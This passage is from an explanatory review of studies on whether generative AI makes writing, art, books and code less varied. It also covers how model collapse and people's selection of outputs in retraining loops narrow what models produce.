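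### What people ask the AI to do

Requests to an AI can also be vague or specific. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Inoshita, Omura and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college. It rewrote each essay three times, using a different prompt each time. One prompt only asked it to improve the essay. Another asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs. The third invited it to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored all the essays on quality and five features of their structure.

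Quality rose from 2.69 out of 6 to between 4.23 and 4.74, depending on the prompt. The table shows how the variance of the scores, a measure of how much they differed between essays, changed compared with the originals:

| Feature | "Improve" | Specific instructions | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links between paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of organisation | −36% | −29% | −52% |
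| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The drop in the first row came mainly from weak essays catching up. With the simplest prompt, the weakest third's score for logical links rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, while the strongest third's rose from 3.49 to 4.12. A teacher would probably welcome that, but the loss of originality in organisation is harder to defend, because the most original essays scored lower after rewriting while the least original scored higher.

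Inoshita and colleagues stress that specific instructions reversed the effect on depth of argument, and conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because essays whose depth scores vary more can still make the same points. Asking for counterarguments, for example, could easily put the same ones into hundreds of essays. The original essays also had little variance in depth to lose, since nearly all scored close to 2 out of 5.

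No students took part in the rewriting. They would have written their own prompts and accepted only some of the changes, so the experiment shows what happens if everyone submits the AI's version untouched. GPT-5 may also have favoured the style of the model whose work it graded, because that was a smaller model from the same family.

### Who moves towards whom

When two groups' writing becomes more alike, one group may have changed more than the other. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time.

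AI suggestions raised the average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54 (d = 0.44). They also made essays more alike within each country, but by less (d = 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans).

To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indian and American essays when only one group had AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing (d = 0.22) and Americans' writing about half as far towards unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, as is the difference between them.

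A program trained to tell Indian from American essays was also less accurate when the writers had AI suggestions, falling from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent. For the emails to the boss, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. This suggests that the writers' style changed as well as their subjects. Without AI, Indians repeated words more than Americans did, but this difference disappeared when they used it.

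The model always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a favourite festival. Indian writers usually kept typing instead of accepting these suggestions. Three of the 36 who saw suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, and the share who chose Christmas was nearly the same in both groups. The numbers are too small to show that the model changed anyone's preferences.

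The suggestions seem to have had more influence on how people described their own culture. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and cows. An essay written with AI described family gatherings, new clothes and a time of "happiness and warmth", which could apply to almost any holiday. People writing about biryani without AI described its regional styles and what to serve with it, while those using AI often called it rich, flavourful or aromatic.

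The Indians' writing may have changed more than the Americans' partly because they relied more on the tool. AI supplied about 53 per cent of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 per cent in the Americans'. The Indians perhaps accepted more suggestions because few of them were writing in their first language. Correcting grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, since the number of errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

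Agarwal and colleagues' main comparison also makes the findings look more certain than they are, because it treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate observations when only 118 people wrote them. However, the experiment may understate the effect on Indians in general, because those who take paid online studies in English are probably more familiar with American culture than most.

### One company's older models

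These experiments took time to run and publish, while models changed quickly:

| Experiment | Model | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT | November 2022 |
| Doshi and Hauser | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 in ChatGPT | March 2023 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Inoshita and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | August 2025 |

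The newest model that any participants used was GPT-4o, which was two and a half years old by December 2026; students in the essay study never worked with GPT-5 mini. Newer models might increase convergence, because people may accept more text from a model that writes better, and because the answers of individual models have become more alike on most measures since 2024. They might also reduce it by following unusual instructions more faithfully. The simplest test would be to repeat the same task with an old and a new model, but no experiment in the table did this.

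All of these models came from OpenAI, and everyone in a given experiment who had AI used the same one. People outside the laboratory can choose models from different companies, which should weaken the effect a little. But Davey and colleagues found that even different models' answers were more alike than different people's, so if people used different models, the suggestions they got would still be more alike than their own ideas.

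## Has published work become less varied since 2022?

Experiments in which researchers decide who uses AI, and for which task, may not predict what happens to published work, because authors choose whether to use a model, may discard most of what it offers, and compete for audiences who might want something different. Several teams have therefore compared stories, news reports, images, novels and computer programs from before and after late 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion and then ChatGPT came into wide use. Writing style has become somewhat more uniform in several areas. The evidence that ideas have narrowed is much weaker, and on one art platform the range of subjects widened.

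### Stories, news and research papers

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) studies more than 880,000 texts. Its observational and experimental parts support different conclusions.

For the observational part, the researchers collected stories from Reddit, local news from the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers from the research-sharing site arXiv. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated the variance of the scores for every month from January 2018. They then estimated whether the variance jumped or changed direction when ChatGPT came out, and whether the share of texts that a detector labelled as AI-written helped predict the variance.

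| | Reddit stories | Patch news | Computer science abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 318,490 | 379,583 | 80,238 |
| Variance before ChatGPT | No clear trend | Rising slightly | Already falling |
| Variance at its release | No clear jump | Sharp drop | No clear jump |
| Variance afterwards | Falling | Falling, barely significant | Falling faster |
| AI share helps to predict variance | Yes | No | Yes |

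Variance fell in the Reddit stories, the abstracts and the Patch articles after November 2022, but only the Reddit stories show a new decline that also tracks the use of AI. The abstracts were already growing more uniform years earlier. At Patch, the drop came as soon as ChatGPT was released, before many reporters could have changed how they worked, so something else may have changed at the site.

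The Reddit result also has weaknesses. Sourati and colleagues found the best prediction with a lag of twenty months, and suggest this is because Reddit's users were slow to adopt AI. But the test uses all of the previous twenty months together, so it does not single out the twentieth. It also requires estimating about forty coefficients from 83 months of data.

The study's headline figure, a fall of 21 to 50 per cent in the variance of writing complexity, comes from its experiment and does not describe published text. The team had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT, with instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and source in the main results. It rose in one, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. The content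 hardly changed, with 87 per cent of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the originals.

As in the experiment with student essays, no writer accepted or rejected the changes, so the result applies only to texts published exactly as the model returned them.

Rewriting also made it harder to infer a writer's traits from a text. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to infer traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from people's writing. The programs' scores fell by about six points on average on the rewritten versions, and their errors were skewed towards classifying Republicans as Democrats and younger writers as older ones. Rewriting had therefore moved the texts towards one kind of writer, much as AI suggestions moved Indian essays towards American ones.

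### Favourite words in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, searched news writing for words that AI models overuse. To identify these words, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, cut them in half, had GPT-4.1 mini complete the first halves, and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

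Juzek then counted each language's twenty most overused words in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by 15.1 per cent on average, while the frequency of comparison words, which the model and the journalists had used about equally often, fell by 4.5 per cent. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The changes ranged from an 89 per cent rise in Romanian to a 33 per cent fall in Persian.

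The model also overused words with similar meanings in unrelated languages. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among its overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, so AI could spread the same writing habits across them.

A rise in certain words does not necessarily mean a loss of variety, though. A journalist who starts writing "emphasise" may be replacing "say", which was far more common, and that could increase variety. Replacing a rarer word such as "underline" could reduce it. Juzek notes that the result does not imply that languages are already becoming more alike. Fitterer and colleagues (2025), whom Juzek cites, found more AI-style vocabulary in English news but no clear sign of homogenisation. The collection's mix of websites also changes from year to year, which might explain the fall in Persian but could just as easily have exaggerated the rise in Romanian.

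### Art platforms

Many artists label the images they make with AI, so researchers can compare people who adopted the tools with people who did not. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) made this comparison on an online art platform. It found that the subjects of AI users' artworks became less novel on average over time, while the subjects of their most novel works became more novel.

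The share of published work that is unusual can fall while the amount of unusual work rises, if people produce much more. Suppose an artist used to post ten images a month, one of them unusual, and now posts thirty, two of them unusual. The share of unusual images has fallen from 10 to about 7 per cent, but the platform gets one more unusual image each month.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, separated these two effects. They followed 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023 and matched those who adopted AI with similar artists who did not. They described each artwork's subject in words and turned the description into a point in an embedding space. Then they drew the tightest boundary that enclosed all of a group's points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The works at the corners of this boundary extend the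 group's range of subjects.

The two groups had similar boundaries until Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022. After that, the AI users' boundary grew faster and had more corners because they posted more works. They had about 2.2 per cent more corner works than the others, but would have had about 2.1 per cent fewer if they had posted the same number.

More people also came to contribute corner works. Before AI, the most prolific tenth of the artists who later adopted it made nearly 35 per cent of their group's corner works. Their share rose after Midjourney, an early image generator, appeared in February 2022, then fell to about 23 per cent by the end of 2023. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it fell because of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could modify and train on unusual subjects, whereas Midjourney was closed.

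This is the best evidence that AI has widened the range of published work, but the measure can overstate variety. Adding a work can expand the boundary but never shrink it, so a group that posts more will tend to cover a larger area even if nearly all of its images are alike. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately left out visual style to focus on the artists' ideas, so their result is compatible with AI images increasingly looking the same. The artists were mostly hobbyists.

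Themes on Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site, became less evenly represented after October 2022. Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, collected 15.2 million works posted there between January 2022 and January 2024, about 16 per cent of them labelled as AI-generated. They identified each work's themes from its tags and measured how unevenly works were spread across the tags. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when the spread is more uneven, rose from 0.85 in October 2022 to 0.90 in April 2023, and was 0.88 in December 2023.

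Two themes account for most of the change. The share of works tagged with female characters rose from 41 to 53 per cent, and the share of adult images from about 20 to over 30 per cent. When Wei and Tyson left out the works with female characters, the Gini coefficient stayed at about 0.79.

Even so, Pixiv's artists had not necessarily begun to draw the same things. Long-standing members posted about as much as before, and much of the extra material came from a surge of new accounts. The mix of work became less balanced, but no kind of work necessarily disappeared. A Gini coefficient would also rise if people added variety by introducing many rarely used tags.

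On Artbreeder, people use generative AI to rework each other's images, whereas on Pixiv they mostly post finished ones. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied 130,882 images from 368 Artbreeder "remix parties", in which everybody builds on one starting image. As a party went on, images became less novel, remixes differed less from the images they combined, and late images drifted towards the site's dominant style of portrait.

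This resembles the automated loop between an image generator and a captioning model, except that people chose what to build on and often wrote the prompts. Those people didn't prevent the drift. Youngblood and colleagues had no parties without AI for comparison, so AI may not have caused the drift. Images that were more novel got more likes, but people were no more likely to build on them.

### Books

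The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. The figures come from Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, the economist who had credited earlier digital technology with a golden age of creative work. In the latest version of their study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they report that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text and that readers used these books less than others, judging by sales ranks and ratings counts.

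According to Waldfogel, the extra titles that digitisation allowed included some unexpected hits. AI has had a similar but weaker effect, increasing the number of modestly used books but benefiting readers much less than the growth in titles would suggest. In the May version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised the value readers got from new books, beyond what they paid, by about 7 per cent in 2025.

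Most of the gap in readership between books made with and without AI comes from differences in who uses it. Inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had attracted few readers, adopted it more often. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. Authors who had published before AI also began releasing more books, while the number they wrote without AI held steady. AI titles have therefore added to the existing kinds of book without, so far, reducing the supply of human ones. Images may be different. Goldberg and Lam (2025), whom Reimers and Waldfogel cite, found that AI tools increased variety in a large stock-image marketplace but sharply reduced the output of images made without AI.

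Like Waldfogel's earlier counts, these title and sales figures do not measure how much the books differ, and nobody on the project compared the books' contents. The surge is also largely confined to Amazon. There was no such surge in copyright registrations or in the ISBNs publishers obtained up to 2024.

A study of novels has the same limits, although it used the books' full text. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre novels self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran a detector called Pangram on every chapter and matched the books with their daily sales. None of the books had a disclosure saying whether it contained AI text.

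| Share of the book detected as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Over a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

So far, AI has changed what authors publish more than what readers buy, but the gap is closing. Books with more than a quarter AI-generated text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about a fifth of all sales by mid-2026.

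Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this flood dilutes the market for everyone. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. Those multiples exaggerate the change because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. It starts with a single quarter's new titles, so the total catalogue would have grown 13-fold by early 2026 even if releases had never increased. Their better comparison covers only each book's first 90 days on sale. By that measure, novels without AI text earned less per book in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. If the fall continues, some human authors may stop writing, which could reduce variety later.

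The team searched top-selling novels for expressions of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the internet. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". These expressions made up 45.0 per cent of the text in the fifty top-selling novels with substantial AI text, against 37.7 per cent in the fifty top sellers without any. In 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes, the figure was 19.1 per cent.

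Successful AI novels therefore repeat more of what is already in print, so their phrasing is less original. They may not be less diverse as a group, because each could repeat different books. Chakrabarty and colleagues also point out that AI may have written some of the earlier books. If some of the matches are with other AI novels, the overlap would be direct evidence that books are converging, but the team did not separate these matches from those with human-written books.

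They expect similar crowding in music, where making a song is also cheap and listeners find songs through shared rankings, but they have no data on it. Counting the AI tracks uploaded to a streaming service, or how often people play them, would measure volume and demand rather than variety. To find out whether music has narrowed, researchers would need to compare the acoustics of songs released since 2022, as Mauch and colleagues did for earlier songs.

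### How much of the change did AI cause?

A fall in variety after November 2022 is not enough to show that AI caused the fall. A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without AI, but cultural trends can reverse without warning, as the variety of American chart music did around 1986. Other events also affect the figures. Pixiv tightened its rules on AI images in May 2023, and some human artists left in protest, so its later figures reflect the dispute as well as the AI images.

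Zhou and colleagues compared people who adopted AI with similar people who didn't, which removes the effect of changes that affect everybody. But people choose whether to adopt AI, and the work of those who do may already have been changing in a different way. Some supposed non-adopters may also use AI secretly. Zhou and colleagues calculated that their conclusions would hold if up to 30 per cent of them did, but that the estimated effects would then be only about half the true size. Non-adopters can also pick up a model's habits by seeing its output. Juzek suggests that AI-favoured words spread this way, which would make any comparison between the two groups understate AI's influence.

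When AI work is not labeled, researchers depend on detectors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews that voice this suspicion, warns that it is hard to say how common AI books are because detectors' accuracy depends heavily on how a text was produced. Sourati and colleagues used a detector called Binoculars, which rarely flags human writing as AI but is less reliable on texts that people and models wrote together, so they probably undercounted AI use.

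Another drawback of using Binoculars here is that it flags text that is unusually predictable to language models, and predictable texts are likely to resemble one another. If people on Reddit began to write more conventionally for reasons unrelated to AI, the measured share of AI text could rise while the variance fell.

Small error rates can also matter over a long text. Pangram's reported false-alarm rate is 0.04 per cent. If that applied independently to each of 300 passages in a novel, a book written entirely by a person would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A single false alarm would move the book from "no AI text" to "up to a quarter". False alarms are much less likely to put a book in Chakrabarty and colleagues' top category, because the detector would have to flag more than a quarter of its passages.

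### The same code, but different methods

Few of these studies can show whether ideas have converged or only their expression. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated the two by studying computer programs submitted to Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve a set problem with machine learning, such as predicting house prices from past sales. Everyone in a contest has the same goal, so differences between programs reflect the choices people made. Burtch collected 61,565 programs that 28,926 people submitted to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

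Many of these programs use random numbers, for example to divide the data into parts. The programmer can set a "seed", a starting number that makes the program draw the same random numbers every time it runs. Most programmers think any seed will do, and many choose 42, the answer to the ultimate question of life in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

When ChatGPT came out, about 42 per cent of the programs that set a random seed used the number 42. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent did. The share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and about 1.2 points a month afterwards. Programmers already liked using 42 as a joke, and AI probably made it a near-universal default.

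To see whether the rest of the code had converged, Burtch removed the comments, masked the seeds and compared the programs in each contest in two ways. The first method counts words and symbols, giving rarer ones more weight, so it picks up how the code is written. The second uses an embedding from a model trained to find programs that do similar things, so it mainly picks up the approach. To check both methods, Burtch wrote test programs that combined five approaches with five styles of naming variables. The first method grouped the programs by naming style and the second by approach.

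For each method, Burtch calculated the average distance between programs in a contest and their effective rank, the number of independent directions in which they differ. The table gives the level when ChatGPT came out and how much the monthly trend changed after that:

| | How the code is written | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance at ChatGPT's release | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Change in monthly trend | −0.0017 (p = 0.005) | −0.0007 (p = 0.28) |
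| Effective rank at ChatGPT's release | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| Change in monthly trend | −0.16 (p < 0.001) | +0.04 (p = 0.17) |

The code's wording became more alike, mostly in routine parts such as variable names, loading data and drawing charts. The parts that call machine-learning algorithms did not converge. The programs that were already most alike converged most, while the most distinctive ones stayed about as distinctive as before. Burtch found the same pattern among people who had entered contests before ChatGPT, so newcomers who relied on AI did not cause the change.

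Burtch concludes that AI has standardised how contestants express their solutions but not the strategies they use. The effective rank supports this fairly well. The average distance is less conclusive. Its confidence interval for the change in approach runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, which includes the −0.0017 found for wording, so by this measure approaches could have converged as fast as wording did.

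Burtch also found some sign of convergence in approach after estimating the share of AI code in each contest, using a program trained to recognise AI-written comments. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, the average distance fell by 0.017 for wording and by 0.009 for approach, and both falls were statistically significant. The effective rank for approach did not change significantly. These mixed results for approach justify the "(Necessarily)" in the paper's subtitle, *AI Homogenizes Syntax, Not (Necessarily) Semantics*.

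Uniform code can have drawbacks even if the strategies differ. Kaggle ranks programs on public data during a contest, then decides the final ranking on data that contestants cannot see. In contests with more uniform programs, scores dropped further from the public ranking to the final one, perhaps because contestants had all fitted the same quirks in the public data. Burtch treats this only as an association.

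### What people leave to the model

Burtch attributes the pattern to which choices people leave to the AI. A contestant may tell it which algorithm to use but not specify the seed or the variable names. The model fills in those details with its defaults, which are the same for everyone, while the choices people make themselves stay varied.

This fits much of the experimental evidence. Li and colleagues found that stories kept more of their variety when people planned them, even if AI wrote the text. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where AI supplied the plot, the stories became more alike. The same idea also explains how Sourati and colleagues' rewritten texts kept their meaning while their style grew more uniform, since the writers had already decided what to say.

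If the account is right, AI should narrow ideas wherever people stop caring about them or trust the model's judgement more than their own. Burtch gives the example of a programmer who wants a bug fixed and doesn't mind how. Kaggle's prizes reward contestants for finding something their rivals have missed, which gives them an unusually good reason to keep control of their strategy. By contrast, Gartenberg and colleagues (2026), whom Burtch cites, studied submissions to a major academic journal and argue that pressure to publish may encourage researchers to write more papers on a narrower range of topics.

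Nobody recorded what the Kaggle contestants asked their AI tools to do, so this explanation is inferred from the finished code. A direct test would compare the prompts with the code to see whether the choices that converge are the ones the prompts left out.

In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and they chose very different methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each one twenty times with the same prompt. The agents chose the methods, wrote the code and drew the conclusions without help.

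The runs didn't settle on one standard analysis, as a simple reading of the delegation account predicts they would. Codex tried an average of 18 statistical models per run and Claude Code tried 53, compared with 16 per team in a sample of twenty human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents' methods were at least as diverse as those of the human researchers.

However, the number of models per run measures individual diversity, not collective diversity, since all twenty runs could have tried the same fifty models. Some other results suggest that the agents were more alike than the people. Every agent planned between 14 and 21 models, while the human teams planned anything from 4 to 21. Codex used ordinary least squares regression, a standard method, in 95 per cent of its runs. Both agents also seem to have built their overall index of support for social policy from a more uniform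 set of survey questions than the human teams did.

Even so, the number of models Codex ran varied from 2 to 58 with identical instructions. Data analysis involves dozens of decisions with several defensible answers, and small early differences can lead to quite different studies. Choosing a random seed is a single decision with an obvious default, so convergence may be close to its strongest there.

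## What happens when models are retrained on outputs people have selected?

Developers collect training data from the web, which now includes text and images made by earlier models. Training on this synthetic data could pass one model's narrowness on to the next, and each round could add to it. Researchers call this repeated training a self-consuming loop. They first studied loops in which each model learned from everything its predecessor produced, and found that keeping human work in the training data prevents most of the damage. In practice, people keep some outputs and discard others, and this selection pushes every generation of models in the same direction.

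### Rare cases disappear first

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, *Nature*, July 2024) used the term "model collapse" for the way models degrade when each is trained on the previous one's output. It can happen even if every model learns its data perfectly. Suppose one work in a thousand is in some rare style, and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 outputs. The chance that the sample contains none in that style is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 per cent. A style that drops out cannot come back, because later models never see it. If the process repeats for long enough, every style but one drops out, and each style's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

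To test this on real text, the team fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had the tuned model write a replacement dataset of the same size, tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. With each generation, the models tended to produce more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also accumulated errors, and the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

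When the team kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Their text-generation method may also have exaggerated the narrowing, because it searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the model's full range.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, had already answered an earlier version of this work in April 2024. They objected that each generation's data had replaced the previous generation's, whereas old books and web pages do not vanish when a new model comes out. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories, and either replaced the stories with the last model's output or added that output to the pile. With replacement, the models' prediction error rose from round to round. With accumulation, it stayed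 level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.)

The team also worked out the error exactly for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship. With replacement, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. With accumulation, it is multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The reason is that the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, and squaring its contribution to the error gives 1/n². After 100 rounds, the error has grown 100-fold with replacement and 1.63-fold with accumulation.

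A model can lose rare kinds of work with little change in its average error, because they contribute little to the average. The same team trained image models on photographs of celebrities' faces. With replacement, the models eventually produced a single kind of face. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, a 2025 paper on weighting real and synthetic data, reports that the final model in an accumulating loop performs worse than one trained only on real data.

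Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined 28 studies in *Position* (March 2025) and found eight definitions of the term. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

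The position paper concludes that catastrophic failure is unlikely, since developers keep their old data and filter new data with growing care. It also predicts that future models will lose some rare kinds of data, though nobody knows how many or how quickly. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the paper is partly a defence of his own work. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) is more pessimistic, stating that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start collapse and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. Both reviews accept that a loop with no real data collapses in theory and that real data protects against this, but they differ on how much a developer needs.

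Common styles are slow to disappear by chance. In the simplest version of the loop, the expected number of rounds before only one style remains is proportional to the number of works each model learns from. With a million works per round and three common styles, it is on the order of a million rounds.

### When people choose what the next model learns

Selection can do the same thing in a few dozen rounds. Midjourney answers each request with four pictures, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A public training dataset called JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures. This kind of filtering is called curation, and Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled it in three steps:

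1. The current model produces K outputs.
2. A person picks one. The chance of picking an output is proportional to its approval weight, w = exp(r), where r is the reward, a score for how much people like it.
3. The next model learns to reproduce the mixture of picks.

If someone compares a picture of weight 1.2 with one of weight 0.8, they pick the first 60 per cent of the time.

When K is large, the sum of the weights on offer is close to K times the average weight, so a given picture wins with a probability of about w divided by K times the average. But each kind of picture also has K chances to be on offer, so K cancels out and the share of pictures of kind x changes by a simple rule:

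pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · w(x) / (average weight in round t)

Each round therefore gives pₜ₊₁ ∝ pₜ · exp(r). After t rounds, the original shares have been multiplied by exp(t·r), which is the formula for tuning a model once with a reward model and β = 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining on people's favourites therefore have the same effect as one round of reward tuning at β = 0.1, without anyone training a reward model.

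Suppose 50 per cent of a model's pictures are portraits, 30 per cent are landscapes and 20 per cent are abstracts, with approval weights of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 respectively. In the first round, the average weight is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.06, so the share of portraits rises to 0.5 × 1.2/1.06, or 56.6 per cent.

| Rounds of selection | Portraits | Landscapes | Abstracts | Average weight | Variance of the weights | Effective number of styles |
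|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.060 | 0.024 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 56.6% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 1.083 | 0.022 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 77.3% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 1.146 | 0.011 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 90.6% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 1.180 | 0.004 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 98.4% | 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.197 | 0.001 | 1.08 |

Nobody in this example strongly dislikes abstracts, which win 40 per cent of the time even against portraits. They nearly vanish because each round starts from the previous round's shares, so the losses compound. A larger training set would not help, since the losses do not depend on chance.

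The average weight and its variance illustrate a lemma that Ferbach and colleagues prove. For large K, the average weight in the next round is

average + variance / average

and here 1.06 + 0.0244/1.06 = 1.083. Approval therefore rises as long as people like some outputs more than others, and it rises faster when opinions of the outputs differ more. With few options the gain is smaller, but it is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance divided by the largest weight. The average can never pass the largest weight, 1.2, so the gains must eventually stop, and they can only stop if the variance falls to zero. From the inside this would look like success, because people like each model's pictures better than the last one's.

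As in reward tuning, only differences in approval narrow the mixture. The variance in the lemma is the variance of approval, which can reach zero while the pictures still differ. If portraits and landscapes both had a weight of 1.2, they would always keep their original five-to-three ratio, and the effective number would settle at 1.94.

Offering people fewer options slows the loop. If they chose between two pictures at a time, the share of portraits would reach 53.4 per cent after one round instead of 56.6 per cent.

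Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user picked 2,500 to train the next model. When the user preferred planes, the model was producing almost only planes within ten rounds. In a second test, the user favoured images that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever their class. The classes' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

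### How much human work prevents collapse?

If half of each round's training data is the original human mixture, the loop in the example settles well short of collapse, at 56 per cent portraits, 28 per cent landscapes and 16 per cent abstracts, with an effective number of about 2.64. Retraining indefinitely then loses about as much variety as a single round without human data. With only a tenth human data, portraits make up 81 per cent and the effective number settles near 1.82. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, a tenth was enough to avoid most of the damage, but nobody was selecting outputs.

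Ferbach and colleagues got a similar result with CIFAR-10. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly equal while approval rose and levelled off. Their proof that the model stays close to the human mixture has a stricter requirement. When users choose among K pictures, the selected outputs must make up less than 1/K of the data, which is under a quarter for four pictures. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the loop in the example settles without meeting it.

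Adding new outputs to the old data preserves less variety once people select the outputs. If the picks from each round are added to a collection that began with the human pictures, and each batch is as large as the original collection, the effective number is 2.44 after ten rounds, compared with 1.40 if the picks replace everything. It continues to fall indefinitely, but more and more slowly, because each batch is a smaller share of the collection than the last. It reaches 1.90 after a little over three hundred rounds.

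*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a different kind of selection. It considers a hospital or bank that cannot share its records and so checks synthetic data against its own small, unrepresentative collection. If the institution tries to control quality by keeping the outputs closest to that collection, it discards rare cases that other institutions would recognise as real.

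The proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that each round keeps a fixed share of the outputs, those nearest the local target. If data accumulate without selection and each round adds 200 samples, the expected variance never falls below about 99 per cent of its original value. With selection, the variance falls towards zero, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In experiments, a shared reference that several institutions built without exchanging raw data reduced this loss of variance. A publisher that screens AI-written manuscripts by their resemblance to its own backlist would be making the same mistake of selecting for nearness to a local target, although the proof covers only a simple distribution with one target.

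### Selection by people with different tastes

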